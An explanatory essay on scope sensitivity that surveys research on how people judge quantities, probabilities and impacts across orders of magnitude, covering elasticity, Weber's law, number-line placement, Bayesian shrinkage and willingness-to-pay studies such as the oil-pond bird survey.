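# Scope sensitivity: how people and language models distinguish orders of magnitude

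## What scope sensitivity is and how it is measured

Scope sensitivity is how much a judgment changes with the size of the thing being judged. Psychologists and economists have studied it since the 1980s, largely because people often respond to an enormous difference in size as if it were modest, or do not respond at all.

Saiewitz and Piercey (2020), in *Too Big to Comprehend*, asked people to evaluate a hypothetical federal spending proposal that covered job training, unemployment benefits and infrastructure. Some participants read that the plan would cost $718 million, and others read that it would cost $718 billion. The two groups supported it equally, although the second price was 1,000 times the first.

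Scope neglect, often called scope insensitivity, is responding little or not at all to size when size matters. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, treat it as one form of extension neglect, a broader tendency for the size of a set to have little or no influence on how people value the set unless something draws attention to its size. People also show extension neglect when they ignore sample size in judging statistical evidence, or the length of a painful episode in judging how bad it was.

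The term developed in research on contingent valuation, a survey method that measures people's willingness to pay (WTP) for goods with no market price. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* traces the idea to a 1986 argument by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about what people would pay to clean up polluted lakes in Ontario. Most later authors cite a survey in which people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds as to save 200,000.

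### Orders of magnitude and logarithms

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. For example, $718 billion is a thousand times $718 million, or three orders of magnitude larger.

Logarithms count orders of magnitude. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the exponent that 10 must be raised to in order to produce it, so log 10 = 1, log 1,000 = 3 and log 1,000,000 = 6. Numbers in between have fractional logarithms: log 2 is about 0.30, and log 718,000,000 is about 8.86. Numbers between zero and one have negative logarithms, so a chance of 1 in 1,000 has a logarithm of −3.

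Two rules do most of the work:

- log(a × b) = log a + log b
- log(aᵇ) = b × log a

Because of the addition rule, pairs of numbers with the same ratio are the same distance apart on a logarithmic scale. The two budget figures lie at 8.86 and 11.86, exactly as far apart as $1 and $1,000. The halfway point between 1 and 10 is about 3.2, since 3.2 × 3.2 is roughly 10.

The natural logarithm, ln, has base e (about 2.718) instead of ten, and equals 2.303 times the base-10 logarithm. This factor cancels when one logarithm is divided by another of the same kind, so either kind works in what follows.

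### Quantities, probabilities and impacts

People can misjudge the size of several things, including quantities (such as a number of deaths or a sum of money) and probabilities. A probability cannot exceed 1, but it can be smaller than 1 by any number of orders of magnitude. Chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000,000 both sound small, but the first is 10,000 times larger.

An impact, finally, is a product:

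impact = quantity × probability × value per unit

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths and a 1-in-10 chance of 10,000 deaths both amount to 1,000 expected deaths. Multiplying expected deaths by the badness of one death gives the impact, and summing the impacts of every possible outcome gives the expected value.

Real cases often have more factors. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) describe a program that reaches 1 million people and raises each person's chance of an intermediate result by 10 percentage points. Of the people who get that result because of the program, 1 in 100 go on to the outcome that matters, and the effect lasts one year. The total effect is 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1 = 1,000 person-years. Adding the exponents of the powers of ten gives 6 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 3.

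Because the factors are multiplied, a reader who treats the 1 in 100 as 1 in 10 overstates the program's impact tenfold, even if they handle everything else carefully. Errors in separate factors can also compound or cancel, so we can't tell from a poor judgment of impact alone whether the person misread the number of people, misread a probability, or failed to multiply. Someone also has to decide what each of the 1,000 person-years is worth, and evidence about the program will not settle that.

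### Elasticity

To compare judgments of dollars, lives and lakes, researchers need a measure that does not depend on units. Economists use elasticity, the percentage change in a response for each one percent change in the quantity. If the quantity goes from x₁ to x₂ and the response from r₁ to r₂, then

elasticity = ln(r₂/r₁) / ln(x₂/x₁)

If a response doubles while the quantity rises 1,000-fold, the elasticity is ln 2 / ln 1,000 = 0.693 / 6.908, or 0.10. A response that also rose 1,000-fold would have an elasticity of 1, and one that did not change would have an elasticity of 0.

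*Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2021) uses the midpoint formula instead, which divides each change by the average of its starting and ending values. The two formulas agree closely for modest changes but not over several orders of magnitude. In the example above, the midpoint formula gives 0.33 and the logarithmic formula gives 0.10, because a change divided by its midpoint can never exceed 200 percent, however far the quantity rises. The logarithmic formula is therefore the right one for thousandfold differences.

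If the elasticity is the same number b between any two points, then ln(r₂/r₁) = b × ln(x₂/x₁), so r₂/r₁ = (x₂/x₁)ᵇ. The response is proportional to x to the power b, which is a straight line with slope b on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes.

| Elasticity b | Response to a tenfold increase | Response to a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 10 | × 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | × 1,000 |
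| 0.2 | × 1.6 | × 16 |
| 0 | no change | no change |

We can also read b as the fraction of the orders of magnitude in the actual quantities that remains in the responses. If b is 0.2, quantities that span six orders of magnitude produce responses that span 1.2. This narrowing of the range is called compression.

Toma and Bell estimated such a slope for 191 US federal employees whose jobs involve evidence about programs. Each employee read descriptions of hypothetical programs and chose the highest cost at which each program would be worth funding. Some versions of a program had 10, 100 or 1,000 times the impact of the weakest version. The elasticity was 0.33, which means that the employees valued a program with 1,000 times the impact only about ten times as much. At a constant elasticity of 0.33, doubling the impact raises the value by about 26 percent. Toma and Bell give 33 percent, but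 multiplying the elasticity by the percentage change in impact is accurate only for small changes. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that power curves also fit some language models' ratings of how gains and losses of money would feel, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37.

An elasticity can also be low because of how the question was asked. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) asked 25 people in Britain to imagine being a minister with up to £100,000 for each of several flood projects. On average, participants gave £13,175 to save one British life and about £76,000, or £7 a life, to save 10,812, which gives an elasticity of 0.19. The £100,000 limit ruled out a proportional response, which would have required spending £142 million. Even if every participant had spent the full £100,000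 on the larger project, the elasticity would have been only 0.22.

Even for small numbers of lives, the average is a poor guide to what participants below the £100,000 cap gave. Between one life and five, the average total rose from £13,175 to about £14,900, an elasticity of 0.07. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler point out that only two or three participants chose the maximum, but two people at £100,000 account for £8,000 of the £13,175 average, and anyone who gave the maximum for one life could not give more for five.

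Not every response follows a power curve. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount, say £14,000, the response is logarithmic. Its elasticity then falls as the response grows, because an extra £14,000 doubles a gift of £14,000 but increases a gift of £70,000 by only a fifth. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004) describes a response close to a step when people value by feeling, which jumps between nothing and something and changes little after that. The elasticity formula can't measure that jump, because zero has no logarithm. The formula also needs a response with a true zero, such as dollars or a count. Doubling a score on a seven-point scale of support has no clear meaning, so for the budget study, reporting that support did not differ is safer than quoting an elasticity of 0.

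### Misjudging a size and caring less about it

If someone says that a disaster with 1,000 times the deaths is twice as bad, the elasticity of their judgment is 0.10. The elasticity is the same whether they failed to grasp how many more people died or understood the figures and believe that badness does not grow in proportion to deaths.

Judgments of size can be checked against a true answer. In *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022) showed about 400 people the costs of eight government programs, then paid them for ranking the programs by cost from memory. Eight programs make 28 pairs, and random ranking would put 14 in the right order on average. People who had seen national totals got 17.9 right on average, against 19.2 for those who had seen the cost per person. The gap is small, but different values can't explain the lower score.

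For numerical estimates, the natural benchmark is an elasticity of 1, meaning that when the true quantity is ten times larger, the estimate should also be ten times larger. A lower elasticity may reflect carelessness, but a person with poor information can also have good reason to pull a guess toward a typical value. An elasticity of 1 does not guarantee accuracy, since someone whose guesses are always ten times too high has an elasticity of exactly 1.

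In another experiment, Boyce-Jacino and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how effective a COVID-19 relief measure would be. Ratings rose by about 36 points when a payment to individuals went from $1,200 to $24,000, but by only about 10 when a national package went from $100 billion to $2 trillion, though both amounts grew twentyfold. The weaker response to the national figures may be a mistake, but valuation questions have no correct answers to check the ratings against.

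Calling a flat valuation a mistake requires a theory of what the valuation should be. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* explicitly gives one, stating that offering the same sum to help 9,000 people as to help 90,000 is irrational if the goal is to help people and everyone counts the same. Under that theory, the value of helping is proportional to the number of people helped.

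Other theories allow much less sensitivity. Economists usually expect each extra unit of a good to add less value than the one before, as when a swimmer gains less from a tenth clean lake than from the first. Dugstad and colleagues explain that ordinary economic preferences permit any elasticity of WTP between 0 and 1, however close to 0. They reject a proposed cutoff of 0.2 as ad hoc and judge their own estimates of 0.13 to 0.58, for renewable energy in Norway, to be plausible. Dickert, Vastfjall and colleagues (2015) observe in *Scope insensitivity* that diminishing value, when applied to lives, means less concern for each person as the number in danger grows. Anyone who thinks everyone counts the same has to reject diminishing value for lives, even if they accept it for lakes.

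The economist Peter Diamond and colleagues proposed the add-up test, which checks only whether a person's valuations are consistent. Apart from the effect of having less money left, what people would pay to clean two lakes should equal what they would pay to clean one, plus what they would pay to clean the other once the first is already clean. A person can care very little about the second lake and still pass. Kahneman and colleagues expect people to fail, because they think a stated price mostly expresses a feeling about a typical example of the good. They doubt that having less money left can explain why stated prices barely rise with quantity, since the sums are so small.

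Changing how the numbers are shown, while keeping the facts the same, can also help show whether insensitivity reflects preference. In Toma and Bell's model, a policymaker puts weight w on a program's impact but takes in only a share λ of the stated impact, mixing it with a prior guess. Her valuation therefore responds to impact with strength λ × w. A response of one third could come from someone who cares only that much and understands perfectly (w = 1/3, λ = 1), or from someone who cares in full proportion but takes in a third of what she reads (w = 1, λ = 1/3). A clearer display can raise λ but gives her no new reason to care, so if her valuations become more sensitive, some of the earlier insensitivity did not come from her preferences.

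When Saiewitz and Piercey gave the cost of the $718 billion plan per household, $5,744 compared with $5.74 for the cheaper version, people supported the expensive plan significantly less. Support also fell among people who had first seen only the total and then saw the household figure. They did care about the cost, but their responses to the total had not shown it. Readers may mistake a household figure for a bill they will have to pay. Saiewitz and Piercey acknowledged this in The Conversation but reported that a feeling of personal liability did not explain the result. They attributed it to people understanding the size of the spending better.

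## Why people compress large numbers

In the budget study, people responded to a thousandfold difference in cost per household but not to the same difference in national totals. Research on perception helps explain why people respond weakly to large differences in general. Explaining why they respond more strongly to the same ratio at some sizes than at others also requires knowing how sure they are of what a number means.

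### Weber's law

Most people can see at a glance that 15 dots are more than 10. Telling 105 dots from 100 is much harder, though the difference is again five. According to Weber's law, what counts is the difference relative to the starting amount:

ΔI / I = c

Here I is the starting amount, ΔI is the smallest difference that someone detects about half the time, and c is a constant. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* uses this formula for judgments of number made without counting. If c is 0.2, someone who can barely tell 12 dots from 10 will need 120 dots to tell them from 100.

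In 1860, Gustav Fechner, a founder of the experimental study of perception, used Weber's law to derive a scale of sensation. According to *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016), he reasoned that a small change Δx in an amount x changes the sensation in proportion to Δx/x. Adding up these small changes gives a sensation that grows with ln x. A brain that stored ln x with the same random error at every size would follow Weber's law. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 12 are as far apart as 100 and 120, so the error would make both pairs equally hard to tell apart.

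Psychologists usually say that Weber's law fits people's judgments approximately. *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?* (Testolin and McClelland, 2020) questions even this approximate fit, using data from two studies that others cite as model examples of the law.

### Placing numbers on a line

If people have an inner scale for number, asking them to place numbers on a line might reveal its spacing. Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2008), in *Log or Linear*, tried this with 33 adults and children of the Munduruku, an indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon with few number words and little access to schooling. Participants saw a line on a screen with one dot at the left end and ten dots at the right, and pointed to where other numbers belonged. These numbers were sets of dots, sequences of tones, or spoken words in Munduruku or Portuguese. A separate block had 10 and 100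 dots at the ends. The only two practice trials used the end points, and participants got no feedback, so the training didn't show them how to space the numbers in between.

The Munduruku generally put the numbers in the right order but spaced the small ones farther apart. They treated 3 or 4 as the middle of the range from 1 to 10, close to the logarithmic midpoint of 3.2. American adults spaced numerals and small sets of dots evenly, but their placements of tones and of sets of 10 to 100 dots bent toward a logarithmic curve. People can't easily count these amounts, so even adults who know that numbers are evenly spaced compress what they have to judge by eye or ear.

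The most educated Munduruku spaced Portuguese number words evenly but still spaced dots and Munduruku number words logarithmically. Age alone did not produce even spacing, since participants over 40 still compressed the range from 1 to 10. Dehaene and colleagues concluded that everyone starts out mapping numbers onto space logarithmically, and that education adds a linear mapping alongside it. *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group*, a study of a people in Papua New Guinea, challenges the idea that everyone has a mental number line.

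Jessica Cantlon and colleagues objected that the inner scale could instead be linear, with random error that grows in proportion to the number, which would also produce Weber's law. In *Response to Comment on "Log or Linear?"* (2009), Dehaene's group answered that people with a linear scale would have no obvious reason to respond logarithmically in such a simple task. They added that people's errors could distinguish the two theories. The errors should be symmetric around the true number on a logarithmic axis if the scale is logarithmic, and on an ordinary axis if it is linear. They thought the evidence at the time, including recordings from nerve cells, favored a logarithmic scale.

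By 2016 Dehaene had accepted that logarithmic placements do not establish a logarithmic mental scale. *On the Origins of Logarithmic Number-to-Position Mapping* (Dotan and Dehaene, 2016) tracked adults' fingers as they moved to each number's position on a line from 0 to 40. The final positions were close to evenly spaced, but partway through the movement the fingers followed a logarithmic pattern. People processed small numbers faster and so turned toward them earlier. When the researchers aligned the movements by the moment each finger began to turn, the pattern disappeared. But processing speed could not explain the logarithmic placements of some children and one brain-injured patient.

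People's placements on a number line can also look logarithmic because they misunderstand the endpoint. Matthews and Chesney (2011), in *Straightening Up*, gave American undergraduates a line from 0 to 0.999 × 10⁴·⁵, which is about 31,600. Most people in pilot tests had taken that endpoint to be roughly 10,000. The students spread numbers below 10,000 across most of the line and squeezed the larger ones together at the right, and a logarithmic curve fitted the result about as well as a straight line. After they saw one slide that marked 16,000 near the middle, their placements became almost perfectly linear, which seems too quick a change to reflect a new internal representation of numbers.

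### Millions and billions

The psychologist David Landy and colleagues asked people to place much larger numbers on a line, such as a million on a line that ends at a billion. On a one-meter line from a thousand to a billion, a million belongs one millimeter from the left end. About half the participants in a 2013 study did fairly well at this kind of task, according to Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers*. About 35 percent behaved as if the words "million," "billion" and "trillion" marked evenly spaced points. Someone who spaces "thousand," "million" and "billion" evenly puts a million halfway along the line, where 500 million belongs.

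These participants spaced numbers evenly within the millions and within the billions, so their scale wasn't logarithmic. They were good at comparing 2 million with 800 million, but many treated 980 million and 2 billion as almost the same, even when the zeros were written out. Suppose each step from one number word to the next, such as million to billion, has length 1. Then 2 million and 800 million are 0.80 apart on their scale, while 980 million and 2 billion are only 0.02 apart, although the second pair differs by more than a billion.

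Errors like these can distort how people see a budget. Nautilus gives the example of the US National Science Foundation, which received $7.463 billion in 2016, or 0.2 percent of the $3.54 trillion in federal spending. Someone who thinks of a trillion as the next step up from a billion could easily mistake that for a substantial share.

*Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation* (Landy, Charlesworth and Ottmar, 2016) found that most or all participants' placements on a number line jumped near the boundaries between scale words. Accurate participants exaggerated the differences between numbers that share a scale word, while inaccurate ones pulled their answers toward the middle of the category. This may partly explain why the budget totals had so little effect. The two totals have the same digits and differ only in the scale word, whereas people can tell $5.74 from $5,744 without one.

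### Efficient coding

Brains may use something like a logarithmic scale because it makes good use of limited resources. They use a lot of energy, and Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, start from the idea that evolution has pushed them to carry as much useful information as their resources allow. The best way to do that depends on which amounts come up most often.

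Suppose a system must represent numbers from 1 to 10,000 with only 40 distinct levels. It conveys the most information if it uses every level equally often. Suppose also that small numbers are much more common than large ones, so that the chance of encountering a number near x is proportional to 1/x. The chance of encountering a number between a and b is then proportional to ln(b/a), which depends only on their ratio, so numbers from 1 to 10 come up as often as numbers from 1,000 to 10,000.

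Each factor of ten should therefore get ten levels, with the top of each level about 26 percent above its bottom. A level that starts at 5 is about 1.3 units wide, and one that starts at 5,000 is about 1,300 wide. This logarithmic scale follows Weber's law. If the 40 levels had equal widths instead, the lowest would run from 1 to about 250 and contain 60 percent of all the numbers the system receives.

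The result depends heavily on the 1/x assumption. *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* points out that a power law with any other exponent favors a different scale. Ganguli and Simoncelli found that their theory agreed well with data on three visual and two auditory attributes, but extending this finding to written numbers is a further step. *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions* says only that quick judgments of written numbers arguably rely on the same approximate system as judgments of dots. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models, whose input is similarly weighted toward small numbers.

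People give compressed estimates if they report the distance on their mental scale without converting it back into a number, or if they are unsure of the reading and adjust it toward what they expected. Even a perfectly logarithmic scale would not compress estimates by itself. A slide rule has such a scale, and its user still gets the right answer by converting positions back into numbers.

### Shrinkage

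Shrinkage means adjusting an uncertain reading toward a typical value, and we can calculate how much adjustment is best. Suppose someone has to estimate x, the number of people a disease kills each year. Before learning anything about this disease, they expect ln x to follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s. They then get a noisy reading r, which equals ln x plus a normally distributed random error with mean zero and variance v.

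Write θ for a possible value of ln x. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, multiplies how plausible θ was beforehand by how well it fits the reading:

P(θ | r) ∝ exp(−(θ − m)²/2s) × exp(−(r − θ)²/2v)

The product is largest when (θ − m)²/s + (r − θ)²/v is smallest. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

(θ − m)/s = (r − θ)/v

and solving for θ gives the best estimate:

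θ = m + w(r − m), where w = s/(s + v)

With no noise, w is 1 and the person believes the reading. As noise grows, w falls toward 0 and the estimate moves toward m. The weight w corresponds to λ in Toma and Bell's model, where λ is the share of a program's stated impact that a policymaker takes in.

On average r equals ln x. Putting ln x in place of r, undoing the logarithm and writing M for eᵐ gives the typical estimate for a true value x:

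estimate = M × (x/M)ʷ

Estimates are therefore proportional to x to the power w, and their elasticity is w. They are too high for values below M and too low for values above it. This rule minimizes the average squared error in ln x. Someone who wanted the average of x itself would multiply every estimate by the same constant, which leaves the elasticity at w.

Suppose the typical disease kills 1,000 people a year, and the prior and the reading each have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. In base-10 logarithms, s = v = 1, so w = 0.5. For a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, the average reading is 5, so the estimate is 3 + 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 4, or 10,000 deaths. The table compares this case with one where the reading is more precise and one where it is less precise.

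| Standard deviation of the noise | w | Estimate for 10 deaths | Estimate for 100,000 deaths | Ratio of estimates (true ratio 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOM | 0.8 | 25 | 40,000 | 1,600 |
| 1 OOM | 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 OOMs | 0.2 | 400 | 2,500 | 6 |

Shrinkage may also explain why the household figures worked better. Most people know roughly what $5,744 will buy but have a much vaguer idea of $718 billion, so for the larger amount v is larger, w is smaller, and the same thousandfold ratio has less effect. Saiewitz and Piercey did not measure noise, though, so this is only a plausible reading of their result.

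Uncertainty about large numbers can explain why people's placements on a number line curve, even if their mental scale isn't logarithmic. Dotan and Dehaene describe an account by Guido Marco Cicchini and colleagues in which people are less sure of large numbers than of small ones. They therefore rely more on their expectations when placing large numbers, and the placements curve as if the scale were logarithmic.

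### When the best guess misleads

Shrinking an estimate toward the expected value is often sensible, because an unusually high reading probably contains an upward error. Across many diseases, the shrunken estimates are closer to the truth on average than the raw readings. If the errors for two diseases are independent and the expectations are right, the ratio of the shrunken estimates is also the best guess at the true ratio. Undoing the shrinkage would magnify the errors.

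But sometimes we know more about a comparison than about either of the things compared. Suppose one program covers a single district and another covers 100 districts of the same size, and someone has only a vague idea of how many people live in a district. If they estimate each total separately with w = 0.5, they will typically conclude that the larger program reaches ten times as many people. The true ratio is exactly 100, and a mistake about the population of a district doesn't change it, because both totals are off by the same factor. If the larger program costs 20 times as much, it reaches five times as many people per dollar, but the separate estimates would suggest it reaches only half as many.

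A badly chosen expectation can cause similar errors. A typical value of 1,000 deaths may be about right for diseases in general but far too low for pandemics. Someone who uses it for pandemics will underestimate the death tolls of most of them, and those of the worst ones by the largest factor. Averaging many people's estimates won't necessarily help, because it cancels their random errors but doesn't remove any bias toward a typical value they share.

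### Noise in lottery bids

If noise causes compression, people should respond less to size when their judgments are noisier. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, tested this by having 28 students bid for lotteries. Each lottery had either a chance of winning a prize or a chance of losing money, and otherwise paid nothing. The prizes ranged from $5.55 to $22.20 and the probabilities from 5 to 95 percent. Students saw each of their lotteries eight times, mixed in with the others, so the researchers could measure how much a student's bids for the same lottery varied. One randomly chosen bid counted for real money.

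When a lottery's prize doubled, its expected value doubled too, but the students' bids tended to rise by less. The ratio of bid to expected value fell roughly along a straight line on logarithmic axes as the prize grew, so bids followed a power curve with an exponent no higher than 1. The effect was strongest at low probabilities, where repeated bids for the same lottery also varied most. At probabilities of 30 percent and above, bids were proportional to the prize in the best purely statistical description.

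Khaw and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people encode both the prize and the probability with noise, the prize on a logarithmic scale, and are also imprecise about the dollar amounts on the response scale. The model assumes that people bid to maximize their expected wealth given those limits. It has three free parameters. It fit the data less closely than a statistical description with 69 parameters, but scored much better after a standard penalty for extra parameters.

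Earlier experiments varied either the prize or the probability and held the other fixed, so the expected value changed in proportion to the one that varied. Researchers therefore couldn't tell whether people misread the inputs or calculated the expected value correctly and then recalled it imprecisely. Khaw and colleagues varied the two independently and found that noise in the separate inputs fitted the data much better. However, their largest prize was only four times their smallest. The evidence for the power curve therefore covers about 0.6 orders of magnitude, and applying the curve to a thousandfold difference is an extrapolation.

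### Uncertainty across many kinds of decision

*Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same link across economics, in about 30 online experiments with 8,200 participants and 89,000 decisions. People chose how much to save at different interest rates, how many tasks to do at different rates of pay, and how much society should pay for a vaccine, depending on how many illnesses it would prevent. They also estimated taxes and made forecasts. Each experiment varied one number, usually over eleven rounds. After each decision, participants gave the percentage chance that it was not their best one, which the researchers call cognitive uncertainty.

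In 93 percent of the experiments, people's decisions responded less to the number when they were more uncertain, and no experiment showed a significant link in the other direction. On average, elasticity fell by 33 percent as stated uncertainty rose from 0 to 50 percent, enough to reduce an elasticity of 0.6 to 0.4. Differences between people explain only part of this. The effect was about a quarter as large when the researchers compared generally uncertain participants with generally confident ones, so the difficulty of the particular problem seems to matter a great deal.

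In the eight experiments that had correct answers, people's responses were flatter than the best possible ones, which preferences can't explain. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause either, since raising the incentives tenfold made no meaningful difference. People were more certain and more sensitive near points where the problem becomes trivial, such as a wage of zero.

Enke and colleagues explain their results with the same kind of weighted average as in the derivation above, but they put the noise in choosing a response rather than in reading the number. Their participants could read the wage off the screen but were unsure how many tasks they should do for it, so they fell back partly on a default answer. People can evidently respond too weakly to a number even when they read it correctly.

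The measure of uncertainty doesn't distinguish among its possible sources. A participant may not know what they want, how to combine the parts of the problem, or the relevant rule of statistics, and Enke and colleagues deliberately leave open which of these applies. They also measured uncertainty instead of assigning it, so a difficult problem might lower both confidence and sensitivity without one causing the other. There is some evidence that the link is causal. Khaw and colleagues cite an experiment by Enke and Graeber in which presenting probabilities less clearly moved people's valuations of lotteries further from expected value.

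The vaccine question is harder to interpret than the tax estimates because it has no correct answer, and Enke and colleagues don't rule out that preferences affect such valuations. The link with uncertainty suggests that some of the flatness comes from difficulty, but it doesn't show how much.

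## How people value harms and benefits of different sizes

Researchers can change the size of a harm or benefit and see whether people value it differently, even though there may be no correct answer to what it is worth. The best-known experiment of this kind was about birds.

### The bird study

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the government to base its damages claim on contingent valuation surveys. The claim would include nonuse values, the amounts people would pay to protect places or animals they never expect to visit or use. Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to find out whether surveys could measure such values. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area about migratory waterfowl that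 die in ponds of waste oil. Atlanta lies outside the birds' migration route, so few shoppers were likely to hunt or watch them.

The 1,205 participants read that new regulations could make owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and that oil companies would pass on the cost. They then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year, in higher prices, to prevent about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 bird deaths a year. Each person saw only one of these numbers, along with the share of the route's 8.5 million birds it represented, in the words shown below.

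| Deaths prevented | Stated share of the birds | Mean WTP | Median WTP | Mean with outliers kept | Mean without the top and bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1 percent | $80 | $25 | $162 | $47 |
| 20,000 | less than 1 percent | $78 | $25 | $127 | $63 |
| 200,000 | about 2 percent | $88 | $25 | $134 | $62 |

The main results, $80, $78 and $88, come from 855 people. Desvousges and colleagues dropped 206 people who gave no number and 95 whose offer of $0 seemed to be a protest, for example because they thought oil companies should pay. They also dropped 18 people with very large offers, nearly all above a quarter of their income, and 31 statistical outliers, 30 of whom had offered $1,000 or more.

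From 2,000 birds to 200,000, the elasticity is ln(88/80) / ln(100), or 0.02. It is −0.04 with outliers included and 0.06 in the trimmed data, so the choice of method matters little. Offers varied so much between people that the true elasticity could be as high as about 0.1, which is still very low.

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, objects that shoppers filled in the questionnaire quickly and that many of them were young. Respondents may also have missed the difference between the two smaller numbers of birds because the stated shares, "much less than 1 percent" and "less than 1 percent", sound alike. The difference between 20,000 and 200,000 birds was easier to see from the shares, yet the mean rose by only $10.

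David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. They found no significant effect of the number of birds on how much people offered. Carson reanalyzed their data on a logarithmic scale and found a significant effect, but his estimate implies that people offered only about twice as much for 100 times as many birds, an elasticity of 0.15.

### Studies of human lives

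Carson and Mitchell (2000) describe a much more careful survey in *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks*. Interviewers visited 237 households in Herrin, a small town in Illinois, and asked about trihalomethanes, weak carcinogens that form when a town chlorinates its water. They used a chart of familiar risks to explain how small the danger was, and asked households how much their annual water bill could rise before they would stop supporting a filter. One randomly chosen group valued three small reductions in risk, and the other valued three larger ones. The last column is the mean offer divided by the share of households that offered anything.

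| Group | Annual deaths avoided per 100,000 people | Mean WTP | Share offering $0 | Mean among those who offered something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller risks | 0.04 | $3.78 | 87% | $29 |
| Smaller risks | 0.43 | $11.37 | 66% | $33 |
| Smaller risks | 1.33 | $23.73 | 42% | $41 |
| Larger risks | 2.43 | $15.23 | 58% | $36 |
| Larger risks | 4.43 | $26.25 | 39% | $43 |
| Larger risks | 8.93 | $44.27 | 20% | $55 |

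People in Herrin were willing to pay $3.78 for a reduction of 0.04 deaths per 100,000 and $15.23 for a reduction of 2.43. The second reduction is 61 times the first, so the elasticity is 0.34, far below the 1 that proportional valuation would give. Popular accounts often attribute the same rise in payment to a 600-fold increase in risk, which would lower the elasticity to 0.22 and so understates how sensitive people were.

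Much of that sensitivity came from people deciding whether to pay at all. Across the table, the risk reduction grows 223-fold, but the average offer among people who offered something does not quite double, an elasticity of 0.12. Different people offered money at each level of risk reduction, and those who start paying only for larger reductions may care less about the risk, which would lower the average. Even so, the pattern resembles the jump in value between nothing and something that earlier work found when people value things by feeling.

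Researchers can also test sensitivity by holding the number of lives saved fixed and changing something that shouldn't matter. David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1997) described aid that would save 4,500 lives in a camp for Rwandan refugees. People valued the aid more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. The researchers also asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Someone who judged the grant by lives saved per dollar would have given the same answer both times, but these people also took into account how many were at risk.

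### Four explanations

Kahneman and colleagues argue that when people state a price, they are expressing an attitude, which is set by their feeling about a typical example. In the bird study, the example might be one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers. If so, people should offer more for a more appealing animal, but little more for a larger number of the same animal. The theory also explains why people's dollar answers correlate highly with other measures of how attractive or upsetting they find an issue. But people would picture the same typical refugee in a large camp as in a small one, so the theory alone doesn't explain why the size of the camp matters.

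Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch proposed in 1992 that people who offer money for a worthy cause are buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing to it. One contribution can give them most of that feeling whether it saves few birds or many. If so, the amount people offer should depend on how worthy the cause seems, and they should offer less for a good cause when they have just paid for another.

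Kahneman and Knetsch supported this account with a short telephone survey. One group said what they would pay for a broad set of environmental services, a second for better disaster preparedness, and a third for rescue equipment and personnel. The researchers regarded each good as part of the one before it, but the mean offers were $136, $152 and $123. When people in the first group divided their total, they assigned only $14 to rescue equipment.

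Carson points out that the first group had little reason to think "environmental services" included disaster preparedness, so they may not have seen those services as the larger good. The $14 also fits both theories, since ordinary economics predicts that people will pay less for something after buying other goods that partly replace it. Moral satisfaction explains donations more naturally than it explains the bird study, in which everyone would have paid through higher prices. Carson also argues that motives are irrelevant to economic value if people would really pay. This is a fair reply if we want to know what people would pay for a program, but it doesn't show that their offers measure how much good the program does.

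Slovic's explanation is psychic numbing, a weakening of feeling as the number of victims grows. Each further death adds less emotional effect than the one before, so responses should rise more and more slowly. Psychic numbing also predicts the result of the refugee experiment, that saving 4,500 people feels less important when 250,000 are in danger. Daniel Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues have argued for a stronger effect, compassion fade, in which total concern can fall as victims are added. They found that people felt more for one child in need than for two, and also gave more, a decline that slower growth in concern can't explain.

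The psychologist Christopher Hsee offers an explanation that relies less on emotion. Most people have no idea whether 20,000 is a large number of birds to die in oil ponds, so they can't easily use the number when they see it alone, and they rely instead on features they can evaluate, such as whether the deaths sound unpleasant. This account fits well with shrinkage. It also predicts that people will become more sensitive to the number when they have something to compare it with, even if their feelings about the victims stay the same.

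All four explanations could be partly right, and we can't tell them apart just by finding that answers barely change with the number when each person sees only one. The most direct test of Hsee's account is to show people several sizes together.

### Separate and joint evaluation

Hsee asked people how much they would pay for secondhand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the one that looked new, about $24 compared with $20. People who saw both offered more for the one with more entries, $27 compared with $19. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect, but most people need a second dictionary to judge whether 10,000 entries is a lot.

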